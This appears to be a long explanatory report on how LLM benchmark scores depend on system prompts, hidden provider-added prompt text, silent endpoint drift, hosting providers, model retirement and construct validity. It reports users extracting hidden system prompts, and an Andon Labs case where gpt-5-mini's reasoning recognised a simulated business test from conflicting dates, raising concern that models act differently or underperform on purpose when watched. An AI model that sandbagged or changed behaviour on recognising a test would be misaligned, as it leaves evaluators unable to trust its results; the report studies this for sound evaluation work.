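They compared six system prompts: the developer's default, three user personas, one that described the model as a skilled Python programmer, and one that described it as highly skilled at following instructions. The default usually gave the best results. The prompt about following instructions didn't help, even though the benchmark measures that skill. Some personas lowered scores by up to 8.2%.

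One persona was a finance manager who wanted a detailed explanation of inventory accounting. It clearly lowered the score of Qwen3-8B but had little or no effect on Llama-3.3-70B. The prompt also asked the model to adjust its response to this person, and adapting a blog post about sleep to a finance manager's interests may make a small model more likely to miss the word count. That explanation is a guess, and Dong and colleagues write that nobody yet understands the mechanism well. The two models differ in both size and developer, so the comparison can't show which of these made Llama's score more stable.

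### The same system prompt for different models

The clearest numbers on how differently models respond to one system prompt come from Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *One Battle After Another*. Their benchmark, EvolIF, simulates a user who keeps changing topics and requirements and gives up after three failed replies in a row. The standard setup includes a system prompt that explains the task. The researchers picked 50 of their 150 conversations at random and ran three models on them with and without this prompt:

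| Model | Replies meeting every requirement, with system prompt | Without | Average turns, with system prompt | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.5% | 52.2% | 15.6 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.3% | 43.3% | 8.9 | 8.2 |
| Llama-4 | 35.7% | 37.5% | 7.2 | 7.7 |

Gemini led Llama by almost 26 points with the system prompt and by less than 15 without it. The ranking stayed the same, but more than 11 points of the gap depended on the system prompt, even though both models received the same one.

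With only 50 conversations, the changes for DeepSeek and Llama could be noise, so this is weak evidence that the prompt hurts Llama. Gemini's loss of 9 points is less likely to be noise. Its conversations also became about 30% shorter, but that isn't independent confirmation, because every conversation ends with three failures, which make up a larger share of a shorter conversation.

Jia and colleagues suggest that more capable models make better use of such guidance. That is plausible, but three models aren't enough to establish it.

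Giving every model the same system prompt keeps the input constant, but the prompt may suit one model much better than another. In their main experiments, Dong and colleagues instead used whatever system prompt each developer recommended. The models therefore received different prompts, which makes it harder to rule out the prompt as the cause of a difference in scores.

### System prompts that set the answer format

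Evaluators often write a system prompt just to get replies their software can mark. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and used instructions such as "Respond only with 'Yes' or 'No'" for many of them. They chose this setup by trying Phi-3.5-mini, a small open-weight model from Microsoft, on Civil Comments, a benchmark for detecting toxic online comments.

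Without a system prompt or worked examples, the software could score almost none of the model's replies because they were in the wrong format. A system prompt telling the model to reply only "True" or "False" fixed this almost completely. Worked examples also improved the format, but they changed the answers too. Half of the examples were labelled "True", compared with only 10.8% of the test comments, and the model's answers moved towards an even split as the number of examples grew. With the system prompt in place, adding examples hardly changed the answers.

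The system prompt mainly made the answers readable to the grader, so a low score without it would have been little evidence of whether the model could recognise a toxic comment. However, this result comes from one small model on one test, and a more flexible grader might have been able to read some of the unreadable answers.

A format instruction can also make a correct answer impossible. For bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles, Desai and colleagues asked for "the single word answer", but the correct answer to 52 of the 1,000 questions is a two-step route, such as "west north". A model that followed the instruction would get these wrong, and 47 of the 53 models scored zero on all 52. The mistake could lower a model's score by up to 5.2 points, and it favoured models that ignored the system prompt. The researchers noticed the problem and left bAbI out of their main analysis.

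Another of their system prompts seems to conflict with the test. One group of questions measures whether a model treats demographic groups differently when the context calls for it, but the system prompt listed for these questions tells the model to disregard all protected characteristics and answer as if the question did not mention them. A model that followed this instruction would tend to fail the questions on which different treatment is correct. Evaluators who have the whole system prompt can find such conflicts by reading it alongside a few correct answers.

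### The app and the API

The system prompts in chat apps such as Claude and ChatGPT are much longer than those in a typical API request, and an app may send different requests to different models.

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its chat apps, in an archive that goes back to July 2024. In April 2026 the software developer Simon Willison, whose notes appear in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”* (2026), called it the only major AI lab to do so. Even these published texts are far from complete, according to Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*. They studied 407 system prompts, most of which users had extracted from products or reconstructed. For five Claude models, they could compare the official prompt with a leaked one:

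| | Official prompts | Leaked prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 3,080 words | 20,215 words |
| Share about tools and protocols | 17.1% | 57.2% |
| Share about safety policy | 34.5% | 8.9% |

Nobody outside Anthropic can verify that the leaked texts are accurate, but four of the five contain 76% to 94% of the official text word for word, which suggests that those four are largely genuine. The fifth, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, contains only 38%. Each category's share of the text is a rougher estimate than the lengths, because the program that sorted the text classified only 35 of 48 sample passages correctly.

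An evaluator could paste the official prompt into an API request to imitate the app. This would add most of the rules about how Claude should behave, but probably not the roughly 17,000 words of mainly tool instructions. Adding those words wouldn't reproduce the app either, because the tools run on Anthropic's side.

An app's system prompt can determine whether the model answers a question correctly. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models for more than two weeks to comply with US export controls. The suspension came after the training data for Claude Opus 5 ended, so Anthropic put a notice about it in the app's system prompt for that model. A user of the app can therefore get a correct answer about the suspension, but an evaluator who asks the same question through the API, without the notice or a search tool, shouldn't expect one.

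ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI built from system instructions, is an even clearer case. According to the text that Willison got the model to output, it should guide students with hints and not answer homework questions for them. If the model followed these instructions on GPQA-Diamond, it would get a very low score, although its knowledge of physics would be unchanged.

Published prompts can also differ from the ones in use. In 2025 xAI posted the system prompts for its model Grok on GitHub. After Grok produced antisemitic posts that July, xAI blamed several instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend people. Willison found that this text had never appeared in the published prompts.

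### GPT-5 and the date

A provider may add its own text to API requests too. The best-documented case began on 15 August 2025, when Willison described two short tests of OpenAI's API in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*.

In the first, he sent GPT-5 only the words "current date", with no system prompt. It replied "2025-08-15", which was correct. A model's weights don't change from day to day, so they can't supply today's date. Something in the served system must have added it to the input.

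For the second test, Willison added his own system prompt, "speak french", and GPT-5 gave the same date in French. So his system prompt had reached the model but hadn't replaced the hidden text.

Another user, Tommy Hughes, got GPT-5 to output what appeared to be that text. It included the date, a statement that the model was running behind an API, a default "oververbosity" of 3 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the line "Juice: 64". Willison couldn't confirm the text, but when he asked GPT-5 about its oververbosity setting, it output "about 3/10". This only modestly supports the text's authenticity, because his question supplied the unusual word and a model that tends to give short answers might have given a low number anyway.

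A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *TO OPENAI*, provides better evidence. It quotes a version with the same date and opening words, and continues a sentence that breaks off in Hughes's copy. Unless one user copied from the other, both extracted the same text. The forum version also includes an instruction to avoid Markdown, LaTeX and tables unless someone explicitly requests them. This could matter for a mathematics test that is graded by searching for an answer in LaTeX, since the evaluator's prompt would have to request that format.

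An evaluator can't assume that the date in a system prompt has no effect on a model's output. Rob Lynch gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task with the system prompt's date set in either May or December. Across 477 replies for each month, the December ones averaged about 5% shorter, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. This was one task on a model that is now obsolete, and shorter code isn't necessarily worse.

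The date caused a more serious problem for Andon Labs, which tests how well models run a simulated business. In September 2025 the company reported that the date was exposing the business as simulated. In one run, gpt-5-mini's reasoning contrasted the user's date of 10 August 2026 with its system date of 17 September 2025, and included a plan to ask whether to simulate the later date. Other reasoning from the model described the simulation as simplified and worked out how suppliers and the daily fee would behave in it.

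Andon Labs was concerned because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. A model might take risks with simulated money that it wouldn't take with a real company's, or deliberately do worse than it could. gpt-5-mini's reasoning is good evidence that it recognised the simulation and that the date contributed to this, but it doesn't show how much the model's results changed. Measuring that would require running the simulation once with matching dates and once with conflicting ones.

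The simplest fix would be to start every simulation on the current date. Andon Labs had considered this but wanted to give later models exactly the same test. It had chosen a future date so that new models wouldn't already know about events after the simulation began. Numbering the days instead of dating them would avoid the conflict in some tests, but not in those that depend on holidays, seasons or dated documents.

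A commenter identified only as Ted, who wrote as a member of OpenAI's staff, asked whether a setting to override the date would help. Andon Labs welcomed the idea. Ted promised to consider it seriously, but worried that many small options would make the API confusing. He later wrote that the API team mostly favoured the change but that it wouldn't happen soon. By offering the setting, Ted also effectively confirmed that OpenAI was adding the date, which Willison had only inferred.

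### What users found in later models

By early 2026, at least one newer model handled the conflict better. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user was testing an agent that had to choose an event's next date from old search results. The user told four models to behave as though the date was 6 February 2026, then asked them the date. GPT-5.2 gave 6 February, but GPT-5-mini gave 12 February, apparently the real date, and reported high confidence.

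Another post in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* quotes what its author presents as GPT-5.2's hidden prompt, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed the text. It sets defaults for formatting, length and tone, including a ban on emojis unless the user asks for them, and allows user or developer instructions to override them. If the text is accurate, it may partly explain why GPT-5.2 accepted the user's date. The quoted passage contains no date, so either GPT-5.2 no longer received one or the author left that line out.

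The same post interprets the line "Juice: 25" as an allowance for reasoning, and claims that GPT-5.2 does some reasoning even when the developer sets the effort to "none". This is one user's reading of an undocumented word. If the claim is true, a score for the model "without reasoning" would still reflect some reasoning.

A wrong fact in a provider-added prompt could affect a score more directly. In *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, users report that GPT-5.4 gave June 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, attributed this date to its system prompt, and would not reliably state later facts. One user still got it to give news from as late as June 2025 without web search. On a test of recent facts, the model might therefore decline questions it could answer correctly.

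These reports are based on a few conversations, and models are often wrong about their own cutoff dates. An evaluator could test the explanation by asking the model the same factual questions with and without a system prompt that gives the correct cutoff. If the score rises with that prompt, the stated date was probably part of the problem.

Asking the model about itself is a much weaker test. In *Stealth Model Swap?*, a user who asked GPT-5.5 for its cutoff got June 2024 in some OpenAI products and August 2025 in another, and suspected that OpenAI had secretly changed the model. Another user said the correct date was 1 December 2025. Different system prompts across the products, or bad guesses by a single model, could explain the conflicting answers just as well.

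These reports show that OpenAI's API was still adding text to some requests in 2026, but they don't show what its newest models receive. An evaluator can check whether a model is given the current date by repeating Willison's first test on two days. If both answers are correct, the served system is supplying the date. If they are wrong, the provider may still be adding other text.

Willison wanted OpenAI to document everything it feeds into the model, and wrote that he would mind a hidden prompt much less if he knew exactly what was in it. Such documentation would also let evaluators look for conflicts with their own instructions before running a test, as they can with a system prompt they wrote themselves.

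### Why providers add text

Some provider-added text gives the model information it can't have learned in training, such as today's date or the notice in Claude Opus 5's prompt. Without today's date, a model may get someone's age or the date of the next Friday wrong. Other text adapts the output to its setting. For example, plain text is a reasonable default for an API because many applications can't display tables or LaTeX.

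A system prompt also lets a provider change a model's behaviour quickly without retraining it. When Grok 4 began searching for Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own, xAI added an instruction to base answers on independent analysis. OpenAI instructs GPT-5.5 in Codex, its programming agent, not to mention goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they are clearly relevant, presumably to correct a habit users had noticed.

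Andon Labs speculated that OpenAI added the date to reduce some safety risk. That is possible, but nothing in the extracted text supports it. A simpler explanation is that the date helps the model answer ordinary questions about dates.

### Whether the added text belongs in the score

A provider could argue that these prompts are part of the product. Developers who build on the API can't opt out of the added text, so a test without it would measure a service that nobody can buy. This is a good argument when the score is meant to describe the endpoint. If GPT-5.4 declines to answer a question because of a wrong cutoff date, its customers don't get an answer either, so an evaluator has no reason to correct for it.

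But the argument holds only if the added text affects the test in the same way as it affects ordinary use, and the date does not. In Andon Labs' simulation, the date in the hidden prompt causes a conflict because the simulated business operates in a different year. A company that uses GPT-5 to run a real shop has no such conflict, because the date in the prompt matches the date on its invoices. The added text can therefore make the test a worse guide to how the product would perform in a real business, even though the text is part of the product.

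A test with conflicting dates is realistic for some customers. A developer may want to rerun an agent on last month's data, and *TO OPENAI* complains that the added date is wrong for users in other time zones.

The argument also applies only to the product under test, so it can't justify using an API score to describe ChatGPT.

Scores are weakest as evidence about the model itself when the provider adds text to the prompt that the evaluator can't remove. According to Andon Labs, OpenAI was the only provider adding the date to prompts sent through its API in September 2025. If GPT-5 had done worse than a competitor in the simulation, the date could have been responsible, and the evaluator couldn't have run GPT-5 without the date to check.

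## Whether the same model was tested: versions, drift and providers

OpenAI added the date to GPT-5's prompt, so the prompt changed every day while the model name in the request stayed the same. A provider can also change the weights, filters or serving software behind a name. Anyone who repeats an old test, or compares a new score with a published one, therefore needs to know whether both scores came from the same model.

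### What "the same model" can mean

For an API user, "the same model" can mean the same name, the same dated version or the same behaviour. A plain name such as gpt-5.5 is an alias that the provider can point to a newer version at any time. Users expect the weights behind a dated version, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, to stay the same, but they have to trust the provider on this.

Evaluators using an API can check the output distribution, which is the probability of each possible reply to each possible prompt. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) counts two endpoints with distributions $P$ and $Q$ as the same if $P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x)$ for every reply $y$ to every prompt $x$ in the set the user cares about. This standard is strict, because different serving software can change the distribution even if the weights are identical, and many such changes would hardly move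 a benchmark score.

Drift is a change over time in the behaviour of an endpoint whose name stays the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) classifies drift by its cause. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but changes how it serves it, for example with new filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider serves a different model under the same name. Google did this openly in October 2026, when it began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Someone who sees only the replies can't tell which kind of drift has occurred.

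### Why identical requests get different replies

At each step, a model computes a number $z_i$, called a logit, for every possible token. The temperature $T$ then determines how the logits become probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches 0, the probability of the token with the highest logit approaches 1. If the same prompt always produced the same logits, a model at temperature 0 would give the same reply every time.

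In practice the logits vary slightly because computers round as they add. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different total. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Successive requests may also go to different GPUs. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks, and the logprobs it returned fluctuated around a steady average.

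Suppose the two leading tokens have logits of 12.001 and 12.000. A shift of 0.002 in one of them can change which token the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that token. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so there are many points where its output can diverge.

Replies to the same question can vary even when nothing has changed, so two different answers are no evidence that the provider changed anything. To show drift, an evaluator has to measure this normal variation and then find a difference larger than that.

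### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known claim of drift comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (July 2023), in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In one test, they asked each version whether numbers such as 17077 were prime. The March version got 97.6% of the questions right and the June version got 2.4%, which many people took as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

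Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that every number in the test was prime. A model could therefore score 100% by always answering "yes", or zero by always answering "no", without checking any of them. When they asked the same question about composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version called nearly all of them prime too, while the June version called nearly all of them composite. GPT-4's usual answer had switched from yes to no, which was a large change in behaviour but not a loss of ability, because neither version had shown much ability to begin with.

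Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers to their test, and accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. This is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's result, since a model that called nearly every number prime would score only about 50% on an even mix. The revised paper attributes part of the fall to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when prompted to. This is also a change in behaviour, and a prompt that got the June version to work through the divisions might have raised the score again.

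The study compared versions that were explicitly different, as Chauvin and colleagues note, so it also wasn't a test of silent drift. An evaluator who had requested the March version by its date would have kept getting it, but one who used the alias could have started getting the June version without noticing.

### Comparing two sets of replies

A benchmark score is a blunt tool for detecting drift, because it reduces each reply to right or wrong. Model Equality Testing compares the replies themselves. The auditor sends the same prompts to two endpoints, or to one endpoint on two dates, and collects several replies to each prompt. For two replies to the same prompt, let $k$ be the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is

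$$D = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

where $\bar{k}_{PP}$ and $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ are the average matches within each set and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ is the average match between a reply from one set and a reply from the other. Suppose two old replies match at 20 of 50 positions on average, two new replies also match at 20, and an old and a new reply match at only 17. Then $D = 20 + 20 - 34 = 6$. If nothing had changed, $D$ would be close to zero.

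To judge whether 6 is large, the auditor can use a permutation test, which pools all the replies, shuffles them into two random groups many times, and recalculates $D$ each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a $D$ at least as large as the original $D$.

Gao and colleagues tried this on open-weight models they had altered themselves. They quantized some copies, storing each weight in fewer bits to save memory. To others they added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text that lets someone identify it later. With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a difference that exists) of 77.4%. The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints that served Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar, and eleven endpoints gave replies that differed from those of Meta's released weights.

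In some cases the test's power is below the median. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that it stayed below 20% against quantized copies of three small models. The test also did no better than chance when a quantized copy of a 70-billion-weight Llama model answered 20% of the requests and the original answered the rest. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. The experiments don't show that any provider does this, but a clean result is weaker evidence than it looks that the real model was tested.

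### Tracking token probabilities

If an API returns logprobs, an auditor can do better with much less text. In the method that Chauvin and colleagues call logprob tracking, the auditor sends a prompt as short as "x", asks for a single token of output, and records the logprobs of the most likely tokens. After $N$ such requests in each of two periods, the auditor averages each token's logprob within each period, which smooths out the random fluctuation. The statistic is the average distance between the two sets of averages:

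$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)} \right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of different tokens observed and $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ is the average logprob of token $i$ in the first period. If the average logprobs of three tokens change from −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 to −0.6, −1.4 and −3.4, then $S$ is 0.2. A permutation test again gives the p-value.

Chauvin and colleagues tested logprob tracking on 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models. They fine-tuned some copies, removed weights from others and added random noise to the rest. They scored each detection method by the chance that an altered model gets a higher statistic than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5. Logprob tracking scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for repeating 100 algebra questions from MMLU and 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. It could often detect a single step of fine-tuning.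 At GPT-4.1's prices, using it to check an endpoint every hour for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for Model Equality Testing.

The researchers then monitored 189 real endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They reported a change only when $S$ was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 involved open-weight models. Choosing an open-weight model therefore does not guarantee stability when someone else hosts it.

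OpenAI's own 19 endpoints showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years of tracking. At the overall rate across providers, 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, they would have shown about six. OpenAI's endpoints seem to have been steadier than average, at least for changes big enough to pass the threshold.

The changes are still only suspected. When Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about earlier cases, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Logprob tracking also can't distinguish new weights from new serving software, or show whether a change would matter to anyone. On one endpoint, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens.

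### Detecting changes from text alone

Most endpoints don't return logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues got them from 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, or 23%. Cai and colleagues report that Anthropic's API returned none in March 2025.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, present B3IT, a method that needs only text. It uses the near-ties between tokens that make replies vary at temperature 0. The auditor sends many random one-token prompts, three times each, and keeps those that get more than one reply. For these prompts, which the paper calls border inputs, two tokens are almost equally likely, so even a tiny change to the weights will usually make the model favor one of them.

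The auditor asks each of five border inputs 50 times to establish a baseline, and later asks each one three times to check for a change. If an input used to get "A" half the time and "B" half the time, three identical replies would happen by chance in a quarter of checks. The chance of all five such inputs doing this at once is only about 1 in 1,000.

About three quarters of the 131 endpoints in one part of the study had at least one border input, which shows that replies commonly vary at temperature 0. In another part, the researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One of these changes is explained by the public changelog of the hosting company Together AI, which records that on 29 January it redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion.

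B3IT is hard to apply to the strongest closed models. Some, such as Claude Opus 5, don't accept a temperature of 0. Many reasoning models also hide their reasoning, and the first visible word comes only after that reasoning ends. This made the method fail on two Amazon endpoints that served OpenAI's gpt-oss models. The endpoints in the monitoring study cost an average of only $0.38 per million input tokens, so few of them can have served the most capable models of the time.

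Closed models change in ways their customers would want to detect. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's replies worse for weeks before the company found them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A benchmark run during those weeks would have produced a somewhat lower score, even though the model's weights had not changed.

### A dated version after a year

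Facchini tested whether a dated version of a closed model behaves the same over time. In September 2025, Facchini sent 5,400 requests to the 14 April 2025 version of GPT-4.1, asking it to read a startup's pitch and decide how much to invest. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied between requests. A year later, Facchini sent the same prompts to the same version.

In 2025 GPT-4.1 offered more money to founders from universities such as Harvard and Oxford than to founders from less prestigious ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. In 2026 the gap was 0.37. Founders with French names had an advantage of 0.30 over white Americans in 2025 and none in 2026. A joint test for changes in nine such effects gave a p-value of 0.005. But the study used only 36 names, and once the analysis allowed for this and for the number of comparisons, no single effect had changed significantly. This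 is fairly good evidence that the endpoint's behaviour changed, but it doesn't show which biases changed.

Facchini also repeated the test after another five weeks to see how much the results vary over a short period. The gap between universities was 0.38, almost the same as before, which makes short-term variation a less likely explanation for the change over the year.

The repeat was even more useful for the newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol's gap fell from 0.34 to 0.17 over the five weeks, but Facchini treats this as instability rather than drift because the gap had risen from 0.27 in the first half of the September run to 0.42 in the second. Claude Fable 5.1's gap rose from 0.71 to 0.88, and this change did survive the corrections. Its October run took 48 minutes for the first fifth of the requests and 18 minutes for the rest, which suggests that something about how the model was served changed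 partway through.

The 2025 record is the weakest part of the comparison, because Facchini's software didn't save the model name that the API returned. The only evidence that GPT-4.1 produced those replies is the code that sent the requests. One repeat is also too few to measure the variation between runs well. The logprob study found no changes on OpenAI's endpoints, but this doesn't conflict with Facchini's finding, because that monitoring ended in 2025 and most of Facchini's year came afterwards.

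### Claude Opus 4.6 in March and April

Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 61 of 68 questions about an invented spacecraft law in March 2026 and 67 in April. Simpson and colleagues call this silent drift because the model name in the request hadn't changed.

Fisher's exact test takes the eight failures across both months and asks how often chance would split them at least as unevenly as seven to one. The answer is about 6%, which falls just short of the usual 5% threshold. But this test treats the two runs as if they used different questions. Since they used the same ones, an evaluator can compare the results question by question. If nothing had changed, a question whose mark flipped would be equally likely to go from wrong to right or from right to wrong. McNemar's test uses only these flips. Its result depends on whether April's one failure was also a failure in March:

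| Test | Data | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher (unpaired) | 7 failures in March, 1 in April | 0.06 |
| McNemar, if April's failure was one of March's seven | 6 questions improved, none got worse | 0.03 |
| McNemar, if April's failure was new | 7 questions improved, 1 got worse | 0.07 |

The totals alone therefore leave the matter open, and the paired results would settle which side of the threshold it falls on. Repeated runs can give much stronger evidence. In March, each of the seven failed questions failed ten times out of ten, so its success rate was probably no more than about 26%. Only one question failed in April, so at least six of those seven must have changed from fail to pass. Even if each had a 26% chance of success, six or more would pass by chance only about once in 600 tries, so random variation in the replies is a poor explanation.

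The difference between the March and April results may have come from the test setup rather than the model. The April results came from a separate replication script. Simpson and colleagues report that the prompt and the test software were the same, but they could easily have missed a difference in a token limit or default setting, and an earlier fault in their software had produced false failures for GPT-5.3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 62 correct answers to 60 over the same month, so if the script was responsible, it didn't help every model. The conclusion that the model changed also suits their company, whose rule engine gives answers that don't drift.

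Running the old and the new script on the same day would have separated the two explanations. If both had scored about 67 in April, the cause would almost certainly have been on Anthropic's side. Another good control would be to run both scripts with an open-weight model on the evaluator's own machine, since the model's weights can't have changed.

### One open-weight model, many providers

When a model's weights are open, an evaluator can run the model independently and compare an endpoint with that copy. Artificial Analysis did this for its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), running six open-weight models on its own hardware as references, with the developers' official weights and recommended settings. It then gave 103 commercial endpoints serving those models the same three tests, which cover tool calling, scientific reasoning and recall from long documents. Each endpoint's index is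 its average score as a percentage of the reference score, and the endpoint counts as below the reference if the index's whole 95% interval is under 100.

| Model | Endpoints | Below the reference | Lowest and highest index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22 | 0 | 97.5 to 101.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 10 | 67.2 to 99.3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 22 | 5 | 78.6 to 104.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16 | 5 | 78.2 to 104.0 |
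| Kimi K3 | 12 | 2 | 91.0 to 101.5 |
| Muse Spark Open | 5 | 2 | 93.4 to 99.9 |

Of the 103 endpoints, 24 scored below the reference. If every endpoint had served its model faithfully, only two or three would have scored below it by chance. The intervals extend several points each way, so they could hide a small loss at the other 79.

Artificial Analysis identified several causes of the low scores. One GLM-5.3 endpoint cut replies off at 16,384 tokens and scored 7.6% on the scientific questions, compared with 63.6% for the reference. Some endpoints did less reasoning than the reference at the same settings. Others passed text to tools that required numbers, or the reverse, so the calls failed. Quantization, which people often suspect providers of using to save money, doesn't seem to have been a cause, since all three endpoints that served GLM-5.3 Flash with four-bit weights matched the reference.

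Epoch AI had earlier found that the choice of provider was the largest source of variation in open-weight models' scores on GPQA-Diamond. In one case, the evaluator's reasoning-effort setting never reached Amazon's endpoint for gpt-oss-120b, so the model scored the same at all three levels. Someone who used only that endpoint could have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help. Epoch AI also found that providers served a newly released model noticeably worse than established ones, which matters because new models are the ones people most want tested. In these experiments Epoch AI counted API errors as wrong answers, which it doesn't normally do, so the results exaggerate how much the choice of provider affects a carefully run benchmark.

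Only the developer can build a reference like this for a closed model, because it requires the weights. An evaluator can compare an endpoint's replies with its earlier ones, which may show that something changed but not which behaviour the developer intended. Some closed models are also available from a second company. Microsoft's Azure, for example, serves OpenAI's models, and logprob tracking detected a change in GPT-4o there in the second half of 2025. If two hosts give different results, either they are serving different versions or at least one isn't serving the model as its developer intended, and an evaluator can't tell which from the replies alone.

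Cai and colleagues suggest that providers could run models on secure hardware that certifies which model produced a reply. This would help with closed models too, but only if the provider agreed to it.

### Retired models

Researchers can test a model for drift only while it is still available. *When the Model Retires* (2026) reports that OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for six models, including GPT-4, o1 and o4-mini. Anthropic retired all its Claude 3 models, including later versions such as 3.5 and 3.7, between October 2025 and April 2026, with 60 to 114 days' notice. Of the four models that Facchini tested in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available through the same route a year later.

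Academic publishing is slow compared with how quickly providers retire models. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counted 8,931 mentions of language models in biomedical papers. In 41.6% of them, the model had a confirmed retirement date within two years of publication. A third of the 172 papers that cited Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after Anthropic had retired it, so their readers could never have repeated the work.

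Providers usually recommend a replacement, but a result for the old model may not hold for the new one. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) compared two Llama models with the replacements recommended by their host, Groq, and warns against assuming that they behave alike. The replacements also ran with a higher token limit and a reasoning setting, so part of the difference may come from the setup. Facchini's study gives a clearer example, in which both DeepSeek V3.1 and its successor, DeepSeek V4 Pro, favoured founders from elite universities. The older model favoured them mainly in the amount, giving them about €30,000 more per funded founder, and funded them 7 percentage points more often than others. With the newer model, the gap in the amount shrank to about €9,000, but the gap in how often founders were funded grew to 33 percentage points. An auditor who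 checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had mostly gone.

Open-weight models can disappear from a host just as quickly. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) tested how consistently models identify the structure of a prompt, using one company's hosted open-weight models in May and June 2026. By 17 August the company had withdrawn 10 of the 15 models the study names, including four of the eight in its main results. Unlike with a retired closed model, other researchers can still download the published weights and run them elsewhere, though they may not get the same replies as from the original host.

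Once a model is retired, evaluators have only what they saved. Sarkar had kept 293 raw outputs, and could still recalculate most of the results and check them against the correct answers. Early on, Sarkar had also reported that DeepSeek's models were inaccessible, but later suspected that a 60-second time limit in the study's own software had cut them off. By then the host had retired the DeepSeek model in question, so Sarkar couldn't test this and withdrew the claim.

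## Whether the score measures the ability it is named after

A test can measure the wrong thing even if the endpoint never changes and every run gives the same score. One question in BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, describes Maria and John, who often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype about men, or it may be bad at noticing when a question has no answer. Its accuracy on BBQ alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

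Reliability is how closely a score repeats when nothing relevant has changed. Construct validity is how well the score measures the ability people say it measures. A score needs some reliability to be valid, but even a perfectly reliable score can be invalid.

A benchmark's name is poor evidence that it measures the ability it names. For *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in their 2025 model releases. They found that different developers describe the same benchmark as measuring different abilities. Their own classification lists GPQA-Diamond, a test of biology, physics and chemistry, under both "Math" and "Reasoning and knowledge".

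### Agreement between benchmarks

Psychologists have long used two checks on whether a test measures what it should. Convergent validity means that people who do well on one test of an ability also do well on other tests of it. Discriminant validity means that scores on tests of different abilities are less closely related.

Desai and colleagues applied both ideas to their 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They first gave benchmarks with similar aims a shared label, such as "reasoning" or "refusal", which put 17 capability benchmarks under four labels and 39 safety benchmarks under seven. They then ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated Spearman's correlation between the rankings for every pair of benchmarks. They left out four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and four on which formatting problems distorted the rankings.

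The capability benchmarks converged but mostly didn't discriminate between abilities. Models tended to rank in a similar order on two reasoning benchmarks, but also on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. Summarization was the only capability on which they ranked differently. Many safety benchmarks didn't even converge. The correlation between two benchmarks that shared the label "refusal", "safety detection" or "bias" was often close to zero or negative, so a model that ranked high on one could easily rank low on the other.

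The researchers also checked the answers to individual questions, using a standard model from educational testing. It gives each language model $j$ an ability $\theta_j$ and each question $i$ a difficulty $b_i$, and predicts the chance of a correct answer as

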